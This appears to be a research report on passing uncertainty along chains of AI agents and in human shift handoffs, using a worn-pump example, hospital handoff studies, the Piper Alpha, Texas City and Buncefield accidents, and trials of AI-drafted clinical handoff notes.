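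With Llama 4 Scout, the probability that the model assigned to its final text gave an average AUROC of 0.63. Averaging the same measure over every agent's output in every round raised the AUROC to 0.70. Giving less weight to answer changes prompted by less confident agents raised it further, to 0.75. Most of the improvement came from including the earlier steps. However, the resulting score only ranks answers, so an operator could not use it as the probability that an answer is correct.

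### Adding up risk along the chain

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate an actual probability of error for each output, as the work proceeds. They treat the agents' outputs as points on a graph, with an arrow from each output to any later output that draws on it. The calculation at each point needs three quantities:

- *u*, the risk that the agent makes a mistake of its own. This comes from its stated confidence or from the probabilities it gave to the words it produced.
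- *r*, the risk already calculated for each earlier output that the agent received.
- *α*, the chance that the agent accepts an earlier output if that output is wrong. Nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong, so the agent reports how far it relied on each one, and the method uses that figure instead.

An output is right if the agent makes no mistake of its own and takes over none from the others. If all these events are independent, the new risk is

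r_new = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − α₁r₁) × (1 − α₂r₂) × …

For the chain of four steps, with every *u* at 0.1 and every *α* at 1, this gives 0.34, which matches the 0.66 above.

In one of their cases, a team had to work out how many hours each of four painters spent on a house. The right answer was 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four, with risks of 0.20 and 0.30. A third got it right, with a risk of 0.05. The agent that wrote the final answer followed the two that were wrong. It reported acceptance of 0.90 for each of them and 0.30 for the third, and put its own risk at 0.10. The method gives

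1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.90 × 0.30) × (1 − 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.47

Most people would check if the risk were 0.47, but might not if it were 0.10. The 0.47 figure depends heavily on the two agents' errors being independent, though, and the agents had made the same mistake. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the risk would be the larger of their two individual risks, 0.35.

Under the formula, an extra source can only raise the risk, even if it agrees with the others. A diagnosis supported by three independent instruments would look riskier than the same diagnosis from one, unless the agent's own risk fell by enough to compensate. This is correct when every step is necessary, but sources that back one another up should lower the risk.

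Liu and colleagues tested teams of four agents, built on small open models, on school mathematics, medical exam questions and programming. The last agent's stated confidence sometimes barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In a chain of Qwen3-8B agents doing the mathematics, its AUROC was 0.505, where 0.5 is chance, and the method raised this to 0.680. The median improvement across all settings was about 7%, though in a few settings the method did worse than the last agent's own figure. The acceptance scores contributed little, since setting every *α* to 1 lowered AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044.

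### Allowing for corrections

In PropUQ-MAS a riskier sender can never make the receiver's output safer. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, drop this restriction. A receiver may catch a sender's mistake, after all, or spoil an answer that was right. Their method, IE-Prop, works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an error, so that each piece of evidence can add to the total or subtract from it:

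1. A small trained network converts the receiver's own signals, such as its stated confidence, into a starting value *b*.
2. A second network takes in the whole exchange, including the receiver's reply, and produces two adjustments. *δ₀* applies if the sender was right and *δ₁* if it was wrong.
3. The method averages the two according to the sender's risk *r*, giving (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁.
4. It adds the averages for all senders to *b* and converts the total back into a probability. This is the receiver's risk, which the calculation for the next agent then uses.

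In an invented example, *b* is −1.4 (a risk of 0.20), the sender's risk is 0.30, and *δ₀* is −0.5. If the receiver copied the claim, *δ₁* might be +2, which raises the receiver's risk to 0.24. If the reply shows that the receiver tested the claim and would have corrected a mistake, *δ₁* might be −1, which lowers the risk to 0.11.

On mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop did better than an estimator that had only the receiver's side of the exchange in 46 of 54 comparisons. Ganguly and colleagues also tested chains of agents, comparing the full method with a version that used only the previous agent's own signals. Carrying the risk through the whole chain modestly raised the average AUROC, from 0.631 to 0.655. PropUQ-MAS still did better in several tests with the largest model.

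A plant would probably have to begin with PropUQ-MAS, because IE-Prop learns from past runs in which someone has marked each output right or wrong, and plants seldom have labelled fault data. Both teams tested their methods with small models on questions with known answers, so it is not yet known how well either method would rank diagnoses of real machines.

### Can one number carry doubt?

Both methods pass a single figure to the next agent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this isn't enough. They start with an agent that chooses a search query and passes it on without any measure of confidence. In one case, the agent gives its top query a probability of 0.95. In another, it gives three queries probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the same query both times. The next agent can assess the query for itself, but any assessment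 based on the query alone must be the same in both cases.

They call it *confidence laundering* when a doubtful choice arrives as a well-formed query, database entry or sentence, and the receiver trusts it because it looks finished. "Pump bearing worn" is an example. The idea is close to Romanchuk and Bondar's semantic laundering, in which a claim gains unjustified status, but the emphasis here is on the doubt that disappears.

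A score would separate 0.95 from 0.36, but Shi and colleagues argue that it would still omit the reason for the doubt, and that different reasons call for different remedies. The receiver should ask for clarification if a request was ambiguous, and search again if a search found too little. The pump example supports their argument. A score of 0.70 could reflect doubt about the sensor, which calls for a portable meter, or doubt about what is causing a real vibration, which calls for an analyst.

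One proposal is to pass on part of the sender's internal state as well. While a language model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A trained program can often use these to estimate how uncertain the model was. In a simple version, a program reduces the hidden states to a score and the sender passes on only that, which brings back the original problem. In fuller versions, the next model receives a few of the lists, or a larger part of the internal state, along with its ordinary input.

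Their experiment used a small model, Qwen-1.5B, which answered questions with the help of a web search. For each question they drew 20 answers and grouped them by meaning. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers fell into group *i*, the model's uncertainty was the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they scatter. They labelled each question as high or low in uncertainty, and then tested how well a receiver could recover the label from different handoffs:

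| What the receiver got | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 0.893 |

This supports their claim less than it appears to, because the label came from *H*, which is itself a single number. If the sender had passed on *H*, the receiver could have recovered the label perfectly. The experiment shows that the particular score they used was a poor one, and that hidden states can replace the compute-heavy step of drawing 20 answers. The case against a single number depends on the argument about remedies. The experiment did not test that argument or whether the receiver made better decisions.

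The third row is the most relevant to a human operator, who can read a description in words but can't use a list of several thousand numbers. Replacing a score with a description in words raised AUROC by 0.118, more than the 0.089 gained by going from words to hidden states. Shi and colleagues accept that people can't read hidden states, and recommend adding a readable summary wherever people need to inspect the handoff. Their proposal also requires access to the model's internals and a receiving model that can use them, so it won't work with agents from other companies that reveal only their output.

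In November the same group published a method that comes closer to what a receiver needs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, have the sender pass on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and some of the associated hidden-state content. When new evidence arrives, the method revises the weights:

new weightᵢ ∝ [(1 − α)bᵢ + αpᵢ] × exp(ρᵢ)

Here *bᵢ* is the inherited weight of candidate *i*, *pᵢ* is its weight based on the new evidence alone, and *α* (unrelated to the acceptance score above) sets the balance between them. The factor exp(*ρᵢ*), learned in training, raises or lowers each candidate's weight, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If *α* is 0 and the factor reflects how well each candidate predicts the evidence, this is Bayes' rule. In the pump example, a high reading from the portable meter would give the faulty sensor a factor near 0 and leave the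 other weights unchanged before rescaling, which again brings the worn bearing to 0.875.

This time the researchers did test the receiver's answers, comparing LProp with four other methods on two models and four sets of questions. In all eight combinations, LProp gave the best answers, by 0.003 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had the highest AUROC. It also processed about 61% fewer tokens than a method that keeps written explanations and has the agent reflect on them.

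They then replaced the hidden-state content with bare probabilities in one version and a 128-token text summary in another. Both versions corrected fewer of the sender's mistakes. This is better evidence than the June experiment that a list of probabilities leaves out something another model can use, although a longer or better-written summary might have narrowed the gap. LProp still needs access to the models' internals, and its builders may have to refit it whenever the model changes.

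The list of candidate causes is fixed once the sender draws it up, so a cause that nobody named, such as misalignment, can gain weight only as part of "other". But a person can read the list, unlike raw hidden states. The next agent could receive the whole package while the operator sees "worn bearing 0.875, other causes 0.125" and the reading that produced those figures.

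## How hospitals and industrial plants structure shift handoffs

Hospitals and process plants had to decide what a handoff should contain long before handoffs involved software agents. Their formats consist mostly of facts and tasks, with less room for the grounds of a diagnosis or doubt about it. A sender can usually fill in every field without including either.

### The items in I-PASS and SBAR

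I-PASS is a protocol for hospital doctors going off duty. They go through five items for each patient, both in conversation and in a written document. Applied to the pump, the items might look like this:

| Item | At the pump | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Needs watching | A judgement without its grounds |
| Patient summary | Alarm at 21:10, 9 millimetres per second against a limit of 7. Bearing probably worn. Single sensor, not inspected | Facts, plus grounds and doubt if the sender adds them |
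| Action list | Take a reading with the portable meter | Tasks |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the meter reads normal, keep the pump running and have the sensor inspected | Doubt, in the form of a plan |
| Synthesis by receiver | The operator restates all this in her own words | Whatever she understood |

Doctors grade illness severity as "stable", "watcher" or "unstable". The receiver learns that the sender is worried, but not why. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that no field of medicine has formally defined the three grades. They think doctors at their two hospitals probably called too few patients watchers, at 1.6%.

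The patient summary is the natural place to give the grounds for a claim, but a doctor can complete it without giving any. In the main study of I-PASS, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), scorers accepted a summary if it had at least three of five parts: a summary statement, the events before admission, the hospital stay so far, the ongoing assessment and the active plans. By the same standard, a plant note that read "Pump bearing worn. Alarm at 21:10. Swap planned tonight" would pass. The scorers also checked the written documents for dated test results and vital signs, which a later reader can weigh as evidence. They scored nine written and five spoken elements, but none covered the sender's confidence in the diagnosis or whether anyone had confirmed it.

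Contingency plans convey doubt indirectly. An operator who reads "if the meter reads normal, keep the pump running" can tell that the sensor might be at fault, but not how likely that is. When the receiver summarizes the handoff back to the sender, the sender has a chance to notice omissions, though the summary adds no new information.

SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation, is shorter than I-PASS. For the pump, an SBAR handoff could read "Vibration at 9. Single sensor, not inspected. Bearing probably worn. Check with portable meter." The assessment has its own heading, so the receiver can see which part is the sender's opinion, which is often less clear in I-PASS's summary. SBAR has no heading for confidence, contingency plans or a reply from the receiver.

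*Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a 2026 review, cites moderate evidence that SBAR improves patient safety, especially when used over the telephone. Results vary between settings, and according to the review, the benefit depends partly on whether staff use SBAR to convey "actionable uncertainty" or just to complete a form.

Doctors disagree about how much any such list helps. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan et al., 2016) reports what staff in an emergency department that already used SBAR thought of I-PASS. Several liked its specific action list, but one objected that the last two items were "meaningless without seeing the patient". Most wanted the receiver to summarise all the patients together at the end to save time, though this would make it harder to catch a misunderstanding about any one patient.

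### Did patients do better?

Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine residency programmes in the United States and Canada, which train newly qualified doctors. At each site they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the protocol, and counted again in the same months of the following year. Nurses searched the medical records and incident reports. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

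Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed the patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1, while medication errors, the largest group, barely changed. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no control group of hospitals, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed about the same, at 3.0 events per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after. This makes a general change in the patients or in how harm was recorded a less likely explanation, though still a possible one. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none, which seems too large a drop for better handoffs alone to explain.

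The effect also varied widely between hospitals. Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine, although handoffs improved at all of them. At one hospital the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0, which could be due to chance. At another it dropped from 54.0 to 29.8. Without that hospital, the raw counts give a fall of about 17% instead of 23%.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the five items. The programme included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, a computer course, feedback from senior doctors who watched handoffs, and a publicity campaign. Starmer and colleagues accept that they can't tell which parts mattered most. Copying the five headings into an agent's template reproduces only the easiest part of the programme, and nobody has shown that this part works by itself.

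The orthopaedic study by Stenquist and colleagues comes closer to testing a template. They built a version of I-PASS into the electronic records at two trauma centres, added fields for antibiotics and blood thinners, and told staff by email to use it. They compared 705 handoffs, some from before the change and some from up to 18 months after it. Eight of the nine tracked elements appeared significantly more often after the change. But use of the contingency field declined over time, perhaps because most patients were stable or because staff did not know the term.

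Readmissions, infections, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients admitted before the change and the 972 admitted after it. This is weak evidence against the template. The sample was less than a fifth the size of Starmer's, readmissions have many causes besides handoffs, and the researchers lacked the resources to search for errors as Starmer's nurses had. Their scoring also could not measure whether a handoff was accurate, as they admit, so "pump bearing worn" would earn the same mark whether or not the bearing was worn.

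Staff may not keep using a form even when they approve of the idea. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, surveyed doctors during a trial of a written tool. 79% of respondents were satisfied with shift handoffs, but staff used the tool only 45% of the time and stopped when the trial ended. In interviews, staff complained about writing entries for stable patients and suspected that the night staff never opened them. Many preferred a chat message because the recipient could reply. One explained that a doctor covering 100 patients overnight needs to know which patients worried the day team.

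### What the receiver takes in

Information can also get lost between a good sender and an attentive receiver. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago after handoffs that covered 72 patients. They asked each outgoing doctor to predict what the incoming doctor would list as the important points about each patient and the reasons for them, then asked the incoming doctor for the actual list.

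*Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (UChicago Medicine, 2010) describes handoffs between doctors in which the most important point failed to get across 60% of the time, although the sender believed it had. The two doctors also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, such as why a patient was taking a particular drug. These handoffs took place in a dedicated room under the supervision of experienced doctors, and both sides rated them highly.

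The 60% figure probably overstates how much information was lost, because it would count as a failure if the incoming doctor heard and remembered a point but thought another was more important. Even then, the sender failed to make the point stand out, which can matter as much as losing it on a busy night.

Some kinds of information did much better than others:

| Kind of item | Communicated successfully |
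|---|---|
| Advice about what might happen and how to respond | 69% |
| Task to do | 65% |
| Knowledge about the patient | 38% |

The grounds for a diagnosis usually count as knowledge, the category that fared worst in the study. For example, "single sensor, not inspected" is knowledge, while "check with portable meter" is a task. The study does not show that rewording the same fact as a task would help, since the tasks may have been easier to remember for other reasons, but it is easy to try. A sender could write "check with portable meter, because the sensor may be faulty", which gives the operator a task and states the doubt behind it.

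Lack of time only partly explains what handoffs leave out. *What are covering doctors told about their patients?* describes recordings of 503 sign-outs, in which hospital doctors brief the colleague who will cover for them. The median length was 35 seconds per patient, enough for about 90 words at an ordinary speaking pace. The fullest version of the pump note, with its three probabilities, takes perhaps ten seconds to say. Yet doctors described the patient's current condition in only half of the spoken sign-outs and 38% of the written ones.

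The receiver asked no questions in 59% of the sign-outs. Someone who hears a firm diagnosis has little reason to ask about it, so a sender who leaves out the doubt also removes a reason to ask. *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care* (Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz, 2008) found that omissions potentially contributed to delayed diagnosis and treatment and to near misses.

More information was lost when doctors signed out the same patient more than once in a day, and 22% of those sign-outs contained omissions or misdescribed the data. Spoken sign-outs were more complete when the doctor knew the patient and felt responsible for them. The last AI agent in a chain often lacks that familiarity with the case because it has seen only the previous agent's note.

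In a simulation in Geneva, 30 doctors each received a scripted handoff of four patients (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024, *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*). The doctors then worked alone with the medical records and took calls from a nurse, including two about new patients. Finally, they had to hand all six patients to a colleague.

Three senior doctors had agreed on what each of these handoffs should contain. Participants passed on 51.9% of that content on average, and only 37.2% of what they passed on was on the seniors' list. Supervisors, who had an average of 6.5 more years of experience, did no better than residents. In 54% of the handoffs, participants gave no warning of what might go wrong next. For a patient with a suspected allergic rash, no participant passed on the advice to stop ibuprofen.

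All the participants asked questions when they received the patients, but only one repeated any information back, and for only one patient. Blondon (2017), in *A Simulation Study on Handoffs and Cross-coverage*, had earlier counted 42 errors in the same doctors' handoffs, of which 28 were omissions and 14 were wrong data. A receiver who watches only for false statements would miss the omissions, which were most of the errors.

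The seniors' list was an imperfect standard, since it contained no warnings for three of the eight possible patients. Other links in a chain would not necessarily lose about half of what matters, because these doctors had no set format, only two of the 30 had any training in handoffs, and they could use the medical records as well as what they had heard.

### Three accidents

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump that had no safety valve. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that forms from natural gas. The day shift had taken pump A out of service for work on its motor coupling, but that work had not begun. Under a separate permit, the written authorisation for a maintenance job, a crew had removed the pump's safety valve for testing and covered the opening with a metal plate called a blind flange. SPE's *Process Safety*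 notes that the crew had not finished by 18:00, when the day shift ended.

According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's bulletin *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), the two shifts discussed the work on pump A but not the work on its valve. Neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the valve permit carried a warning not to start the pump, but someone had marked the permit "SUSP", for suspended, and left it on a desk.

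Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and would not restart. The night shift knew pump A was out of service but believed maintenance had not started. They found the permit for pump A but did not know about the one for the valve, so they reconnected the motor and started the pump. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen concluded that the first explosion most likely came from condensate leaking through the blind flange. The *Loss Prevention Bulletin* estimates that as little as 30 kilograms leaked over 30 seconds. The inquiry had to reconstruct these events from little physical evidence, and no senior member of the platform's management team had survived.

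The night shift was right about the pump work but wrongly inferred from it that the pump was fit to run. They had looked at the paperwork, but The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* explains that the way the platform organised its permits would have kept them from learning about the valve. They would have found the same single permit whether or not the valve was in place, so their search was no evidence that it was. A note covering only pump A's motor would not have saved them, however honestly the outgoing shift stated its confidence. They needed to know which equipment the outgoing shift's information did and did not cover.

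In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. The night shift knew it had filled part of the unit, but wrote in the log only that it had brought in some raffinate, the liquid the unit processed, without giving the amount. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the night shift had not clearly told the day shift how full the unit was. In the morning, the day shift resumed the feed to a tower that already held more than the start-up procedure called for.

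BP had no requirement for what its operators should communicate at a shift change. During the same start-up, staff used telephone and radio to pass on an instruction about where to send the raffinate, but didn't write it down, and two operators understood it differently. The control room operator closed a valve in response, and an outside operator opened the same valve by hand.

The Buncefield fuel depot exploded in December 2005 after a storage tank overfilled. British investigators found that supervisors had been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, partly because of poor handover procedures. The tank's level gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and supervisors had recorded only some of these faults. On the night the tank overfilled, the gauge stuck again and showed a steady level while the tank kept filling.

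Of the three cases, Buncefield is the most similar to the pump with one vibration sensor. A supervisor who knew the gauge's full history would have had good reason to doubt a steady reading, but an incomplete log made the gauge look more reliable than it was. An agent that reports a sensor reading should include the sensor's known faults, because they are part of the grounds for anything it infers from that reading.

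### Guidance for plants and control rooms

*Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) traces the recognition of shift handover as a key issue to Piper Alpha, and British guidance on handovers was available well before the Buncefield explosion in 2005. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes how BP's Grangemouth refinery assessed its handovers against a model of good practice and made measurable improvements.

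ABS, an American organisation that certifies ships and offshore structures, lists the advice that HSE gave in 2006:

- Hold every handover face to face, so that the two crews can question each other.
- Allow enough time, without distractions, and match it to the risk of the operation.
- Finish risky work, such as critical maintenance, within one shift.
- Set company standards for the key information that a handover must include.

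ABS adds that the third point is often impossible in practice. At Piper Alpha, a valve test that ran past 18:00 was enough to prevent it. HSE also recommends designing logs around operators' needs and involving operators in any change to the system.

Companies did not always follow such advice. According to a summary by the Energy Institute, a professional body, HSE's research on 16 offshore companies found that some had never defined what information a handover required, some gave little training, and some rarely or never audited their handovers. There had also been accidents at some companies involving miscommunication at handover about maintenance or the state of the plant.

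Incoming staff can rely less on outgoing staff if they read the log first. Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* describes a review in which 12 of 14 papers on energy production treated this as a top priority. The review also found drawbacks in rigid checklists, which can leave out context that fits under no heading.

Control rooms where mistakes can be serious have developed similar habits. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) observed handoffs at a NASA space centre, nuclear power plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre, and identified 21 strategies. Incoming staff looked through past data before the conversation and raised topics of their own. Outgoing staff could delay transferring responsibility if they were worried about the state of the process. The researchers did not test which strategies prevented errors, so their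 list describes what careful organisations do but not which strategies are necessary.

In one of the strategies, which bears directly on confidence, the outgoing team explains its attitude to possible changes of plan. The incoming team can then tell how firmly the outgoing team held the current plan. At the pump, the sender might say, "we would swap it tonight only if the portable meter confirms the reading". The operator then knows what the sender would have done with more evidence, which is hard to infer from a probability alone.

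### What carries over to AI agents

An agent can fill in every field for every pump on every shift, so the poor uptake that Kapuria and colleagues saw need not recur. But an operator reading a dozen lines still wants to know which of them the sender judged to be a concern, and longer entries for healthy pumps will make that harder to see.

A completed form may also mean less when an agent fills it in. A busy doctor who writes a contingency plan has probably thought of something specific that could go wrong, whereas a language model is likely to write one just because the template has a field for it. Starmer and colleagues also gave credit for an explicit statement that the sender expected no problems, which an agent could easily supply by default. A plant that adopts such a form should therefore check the entries against the sensor data and the maintenance log, not just count the completed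 fields.

The Chicago figures are a reasonable guide for notes that people will read, but they may not apply to notes between agents. Sun and colleagues found that firm requirements became caveats when one agent passed them to another, so a doubt written as a task could also be weakened.

Reading back also needs adapting. A person needs some understanding to restate a handoff in her own words, but a language model with the note in its context can restate "single sensor, not inspected" and still recommend a swap as though the diagnosis were certain. It would be more revealing to ask the receiving agent which meter reading would make it leave the pump running.

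When the sender is gone, a receiving agent can still search the records, and faster than a night shift could, perhaps checking every open permit on a platform in seconds. At Piper Alpha, this would have helped only if the valve permit had been in the system and linked to pump A. Searching incomplete records falsely reassures an agent, just as it did the crew.

HSE advises finishing risky work within one shift, and agent handoffs could follow a similar rule. An agent's context might be compacted into a summary halfway through isolating a pump. Software could trigger the summary earlier, when the equipment is safe and no check is half done. If that isn't possible, the agent should start the note with a list of every unfinished step, including any valve that somebody has removed and not put back.

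## Writing a handoff from an AI system to a human shift

An AI system that writes the note for the night shift usually has two accounts of the day to draw on. The plant's logs are exact and timestamped, but they contain only what the equipment is set up to record. The day crew's reports cover things no sensor picks up, such as what the crew was trying to do and why they stopped, but they have gaps and mistakes because people write them from memory at the end of a shift.

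The simplest approach is to give both accounts to a language model and ask for a summary. The model has to spot contradictions, separate old facts from current ones and avoid adding anything in a single pass, and the reader can't see how it did so. Bishop, Stull and colleagues tested an alternative that breaks the job into steps in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026).

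### From two accounts to one report

Their setting was a computer game in which players look after patients on a hospital floor. The software works as follows:

1. It turns each account into short facts of a few fixed types, such as where a person is or what a patient needs. Simple rules can do this for the log, because its entries always have the same form. For the player's report, a language model first rewrites the sentences in standard wording.
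2. It matches the people and objects in the two accounts. If the player wrote "someone to the north", a language model tries to work out who that was and labels the answer resolved, ambiguous or unresolvable.
3. It compares the facts. A fact from the player's report is confirmed if the log contains the same fact, new if the log has nothing on it, and conflicting if the two can't both be true. The software keeps both sides of a conflict and flags them.
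4. It removes facts that later events have overtaken. Once the log shows that Lily received her medicine, "Lily needs medicine" goes.
5. It groups the remaining facts by room and patient, which gave better reports than a flat list.
6. A language model writes the report from the grouped facts.

Suppose the plant's maintenance system lists the standby pump as out of service, but a technician's shift report describes it as repaired and ready. A one-pass summary might mention only one of these records. If the AI system flagged the conflict in its note, the night operator would know to check the pump before relying on it.

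Removing old facts needs more care in a plant than in a game. If software at Buncefield had deleted the record of each fault in the sticking level gauge as soon as the gauge moved again, the handoff would have described the gauge as working. Software could delete the open fault but keep a count of past faults.

### How much the extra steps helped

Thirteen students each played for ten minutes, with a two-minute memory puzzle halfway through to distract them. They then had five minutes to write a report for someone who would take over. Nobody could finish the game, so all five patients still needed something. The log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, where patients explained what they needed.

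For each of the 13 unfinished games, Bishop and colleagues compared five reports: the player's own, a short and an exhaustive report from the full method, a short report from the log alone, and a direct summary of both accounts. The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote all the generated reports. A formula based on the game's map estimated how much searching each report would save a successor and how much its false statements would waste. The combined cost below is the searching still left to do plus three times the waste. All figures are medians:

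| Report | Cost of false statements | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own | 136 | 1,151 |
| Log alone | 0 | 275 |
| Both accounts, full method, short | 46 | 370 |
| Both accounts, direct summary | 180 | 773 |

The short report from both accounts would save a successor 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the player's own report. The direct summary was about as useful, with no significant difference, but its false statements would do about four times as much harm as those in the short report. It repeated the players' mistakes and added details found in neither account.

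The player's report was less clearly worth adding to the log. It made the result significantly more useful, but it also added errors that the log couldn't expose, and the combined penalty was higher than for the log alone. Bishop and colleagues chose the factor of three by hand and drew no conclusions from the combined penalty. A plant would need its own factor, and three could be too high, since the missing fact about the safety valve at Piper Alpha did as much harm as a false one could have done.

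The advantage over a direct summary may also be temporary. When the researchers repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, its direct summaries saved more searching than any other reports and contained no more misinformation than its structured ones. The small model with the extra steps came close to the large model without them, so the steps would suit a plant that runs small models on its own computers. For a plant with access to a strong model, the better reason to use the steps is that an investigator can later look up every fact and conflict behind the note.

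Nobody took over a game using these reports, so the figures measure what the reports contained, not how well a successor would have done. The researchers also built the game so that its log was always right. But at the pump, the main alternative to a worn bearing is that the log is wrong, so plant software can't treat agreement with a sensor as confirmation while that sensor is in doubt.

The finished reports also left out where each fact came from, although the software stored this information and gave it to the model that wrote them. A reader couldn't tell a fact that both accounts supported from one that rested on a player's memory. Bishop and colleagues suggest a report in two parts, with confirmed facts first and then the sender's observations, labelled as unverified.

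The second part could also hold advice. On average, 35% of the clauses in a player's report passed on lessons from experience, such as focusing on one patient at a time, and none of the software's fact types covered them. At a plant, a similar lesson might be an operator's remark that a certain valve sticks in cold weather.

### AI-drafted notes in hospitals

Hospitals have tried AI-drafted handoff notes on real patient records. The first trials used models that are now well out of date, so their error rates no longer apply, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

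Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 to draft notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward (*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*). Three emergency doctors rated the drafts for 50 patients alongside the notes doctors had written. On a scale from 1 to 5, the drafts scored 4.04 for usefulness and the doctors' notes 4.36. The rate of incorrect content was 9.6% in the drafts and 2.0% in the doctors' notes.

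Invented facts were rare and mostly harmless. The serious risks came from omissions and faulty reasoning, which the raters placed at the second-worst of five levels of harm in 8.7% and 7.3% of their ratings, respectively. They gave none of the doctors' notes that rating for either problem. Yet the drafts scored higher than the doctors' notes on standard automatic measures, which favor detail and similarity to a reference text. A plant that relied on such scores could choose the worse notes.

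In early 2024, emergency staff at a New York hospital checked 50 summaries by GPT-4 during their shifts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (Genes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports safety concerns in 6% of cases. Staff noted six omissions of details such as medicines and test results. In eight comments, they disagreed with how the model had described a patient's stability, vital signs or tests. These staff were handing off the patients and could fill the gaps from memory, but a doctor receiving a patient might not have noticed that anything was missing.

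*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which nurses at three Taiwanese hospitals used drafts by Gemini 1.5 Pro in routine work from October to December 2024. During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. Stricter instructions and review by nurses did not lower the risk enough, so the hospitals stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the original readings instead.

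The time per patient fell from about 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5, although the researchers had only one month of earlier data for comparison. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. At one hospital, each of the three shifts has the same number of edited drafts in October as in November, which looks like a copying error. Nobody classified the edits, so they could be corrections or matters of taste. It is also unclear whether nurses approved the other drafts because the drafts were right or because the shift was ending.

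The new form also had the model draft the nursing recommendations, which nurses had previously written in a blank field. The hospitals' instructions told the model not to make inferences, but a recommendation is an inference. A receiving nurse would want to know that a model had drafted the recommendations.

Later comparisons are more favorable to the models. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency doctors compared one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o and by doctors for 99 visits, without knowing which was which. They rated the model's summaries higher for accuracy, at 4.18 against 3.40, and preferred them in 50 cases, compared with 38 for the doctors' summaries. But they checked both versions against records from an earlier hospital stay, so a doctor's summary could be marked down for including something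 learned at the bedside.

Omissions remain a weakness of AI-written summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers 292 pairs of documents from a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Reviewers found the AI versions about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI versions, compared with 95.5% of the doctors'.

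### Inferences written as facts

*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying error for a receiver. GPT-4o summarised 31 telephone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks, and junior doctors compared the summaries with the recordings. Several times, the summary listed a drug as given when a doctor on the call had said only that it was under consideration or ready to give. A receiving doctor who believed the summary might withhold a drug the patient still needed.

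The model also drew conclusions that nobody on the call had stated. For example, one patient was confused and had a history of cirrhosis, and the model inferred brain dysfunction caused by liver disease. The raters marked such statements as hallucinations even when they were medically reasonable. That seems right for a handoff, because the receiver would take the model's diagnosis for the referring doctor's. "Pump bearing worn" likewise states an inference without marking it as the system's own.

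Seven of the 31 summaries contained times that the model had inferred. This may be partly because the researchers instructed it to give the number of minutes since the chest pain began, whether or not anyone had mentioned it. A template for plant notes should therefore accept "unknown" and "not checked" in every field. The raters' scores agreed only slightly, so the study is better evidence for the kinds of error than for their frequency. Wrenn and colleagues suggest quoting the transcript for critical information, so that a doctor can confirm it.

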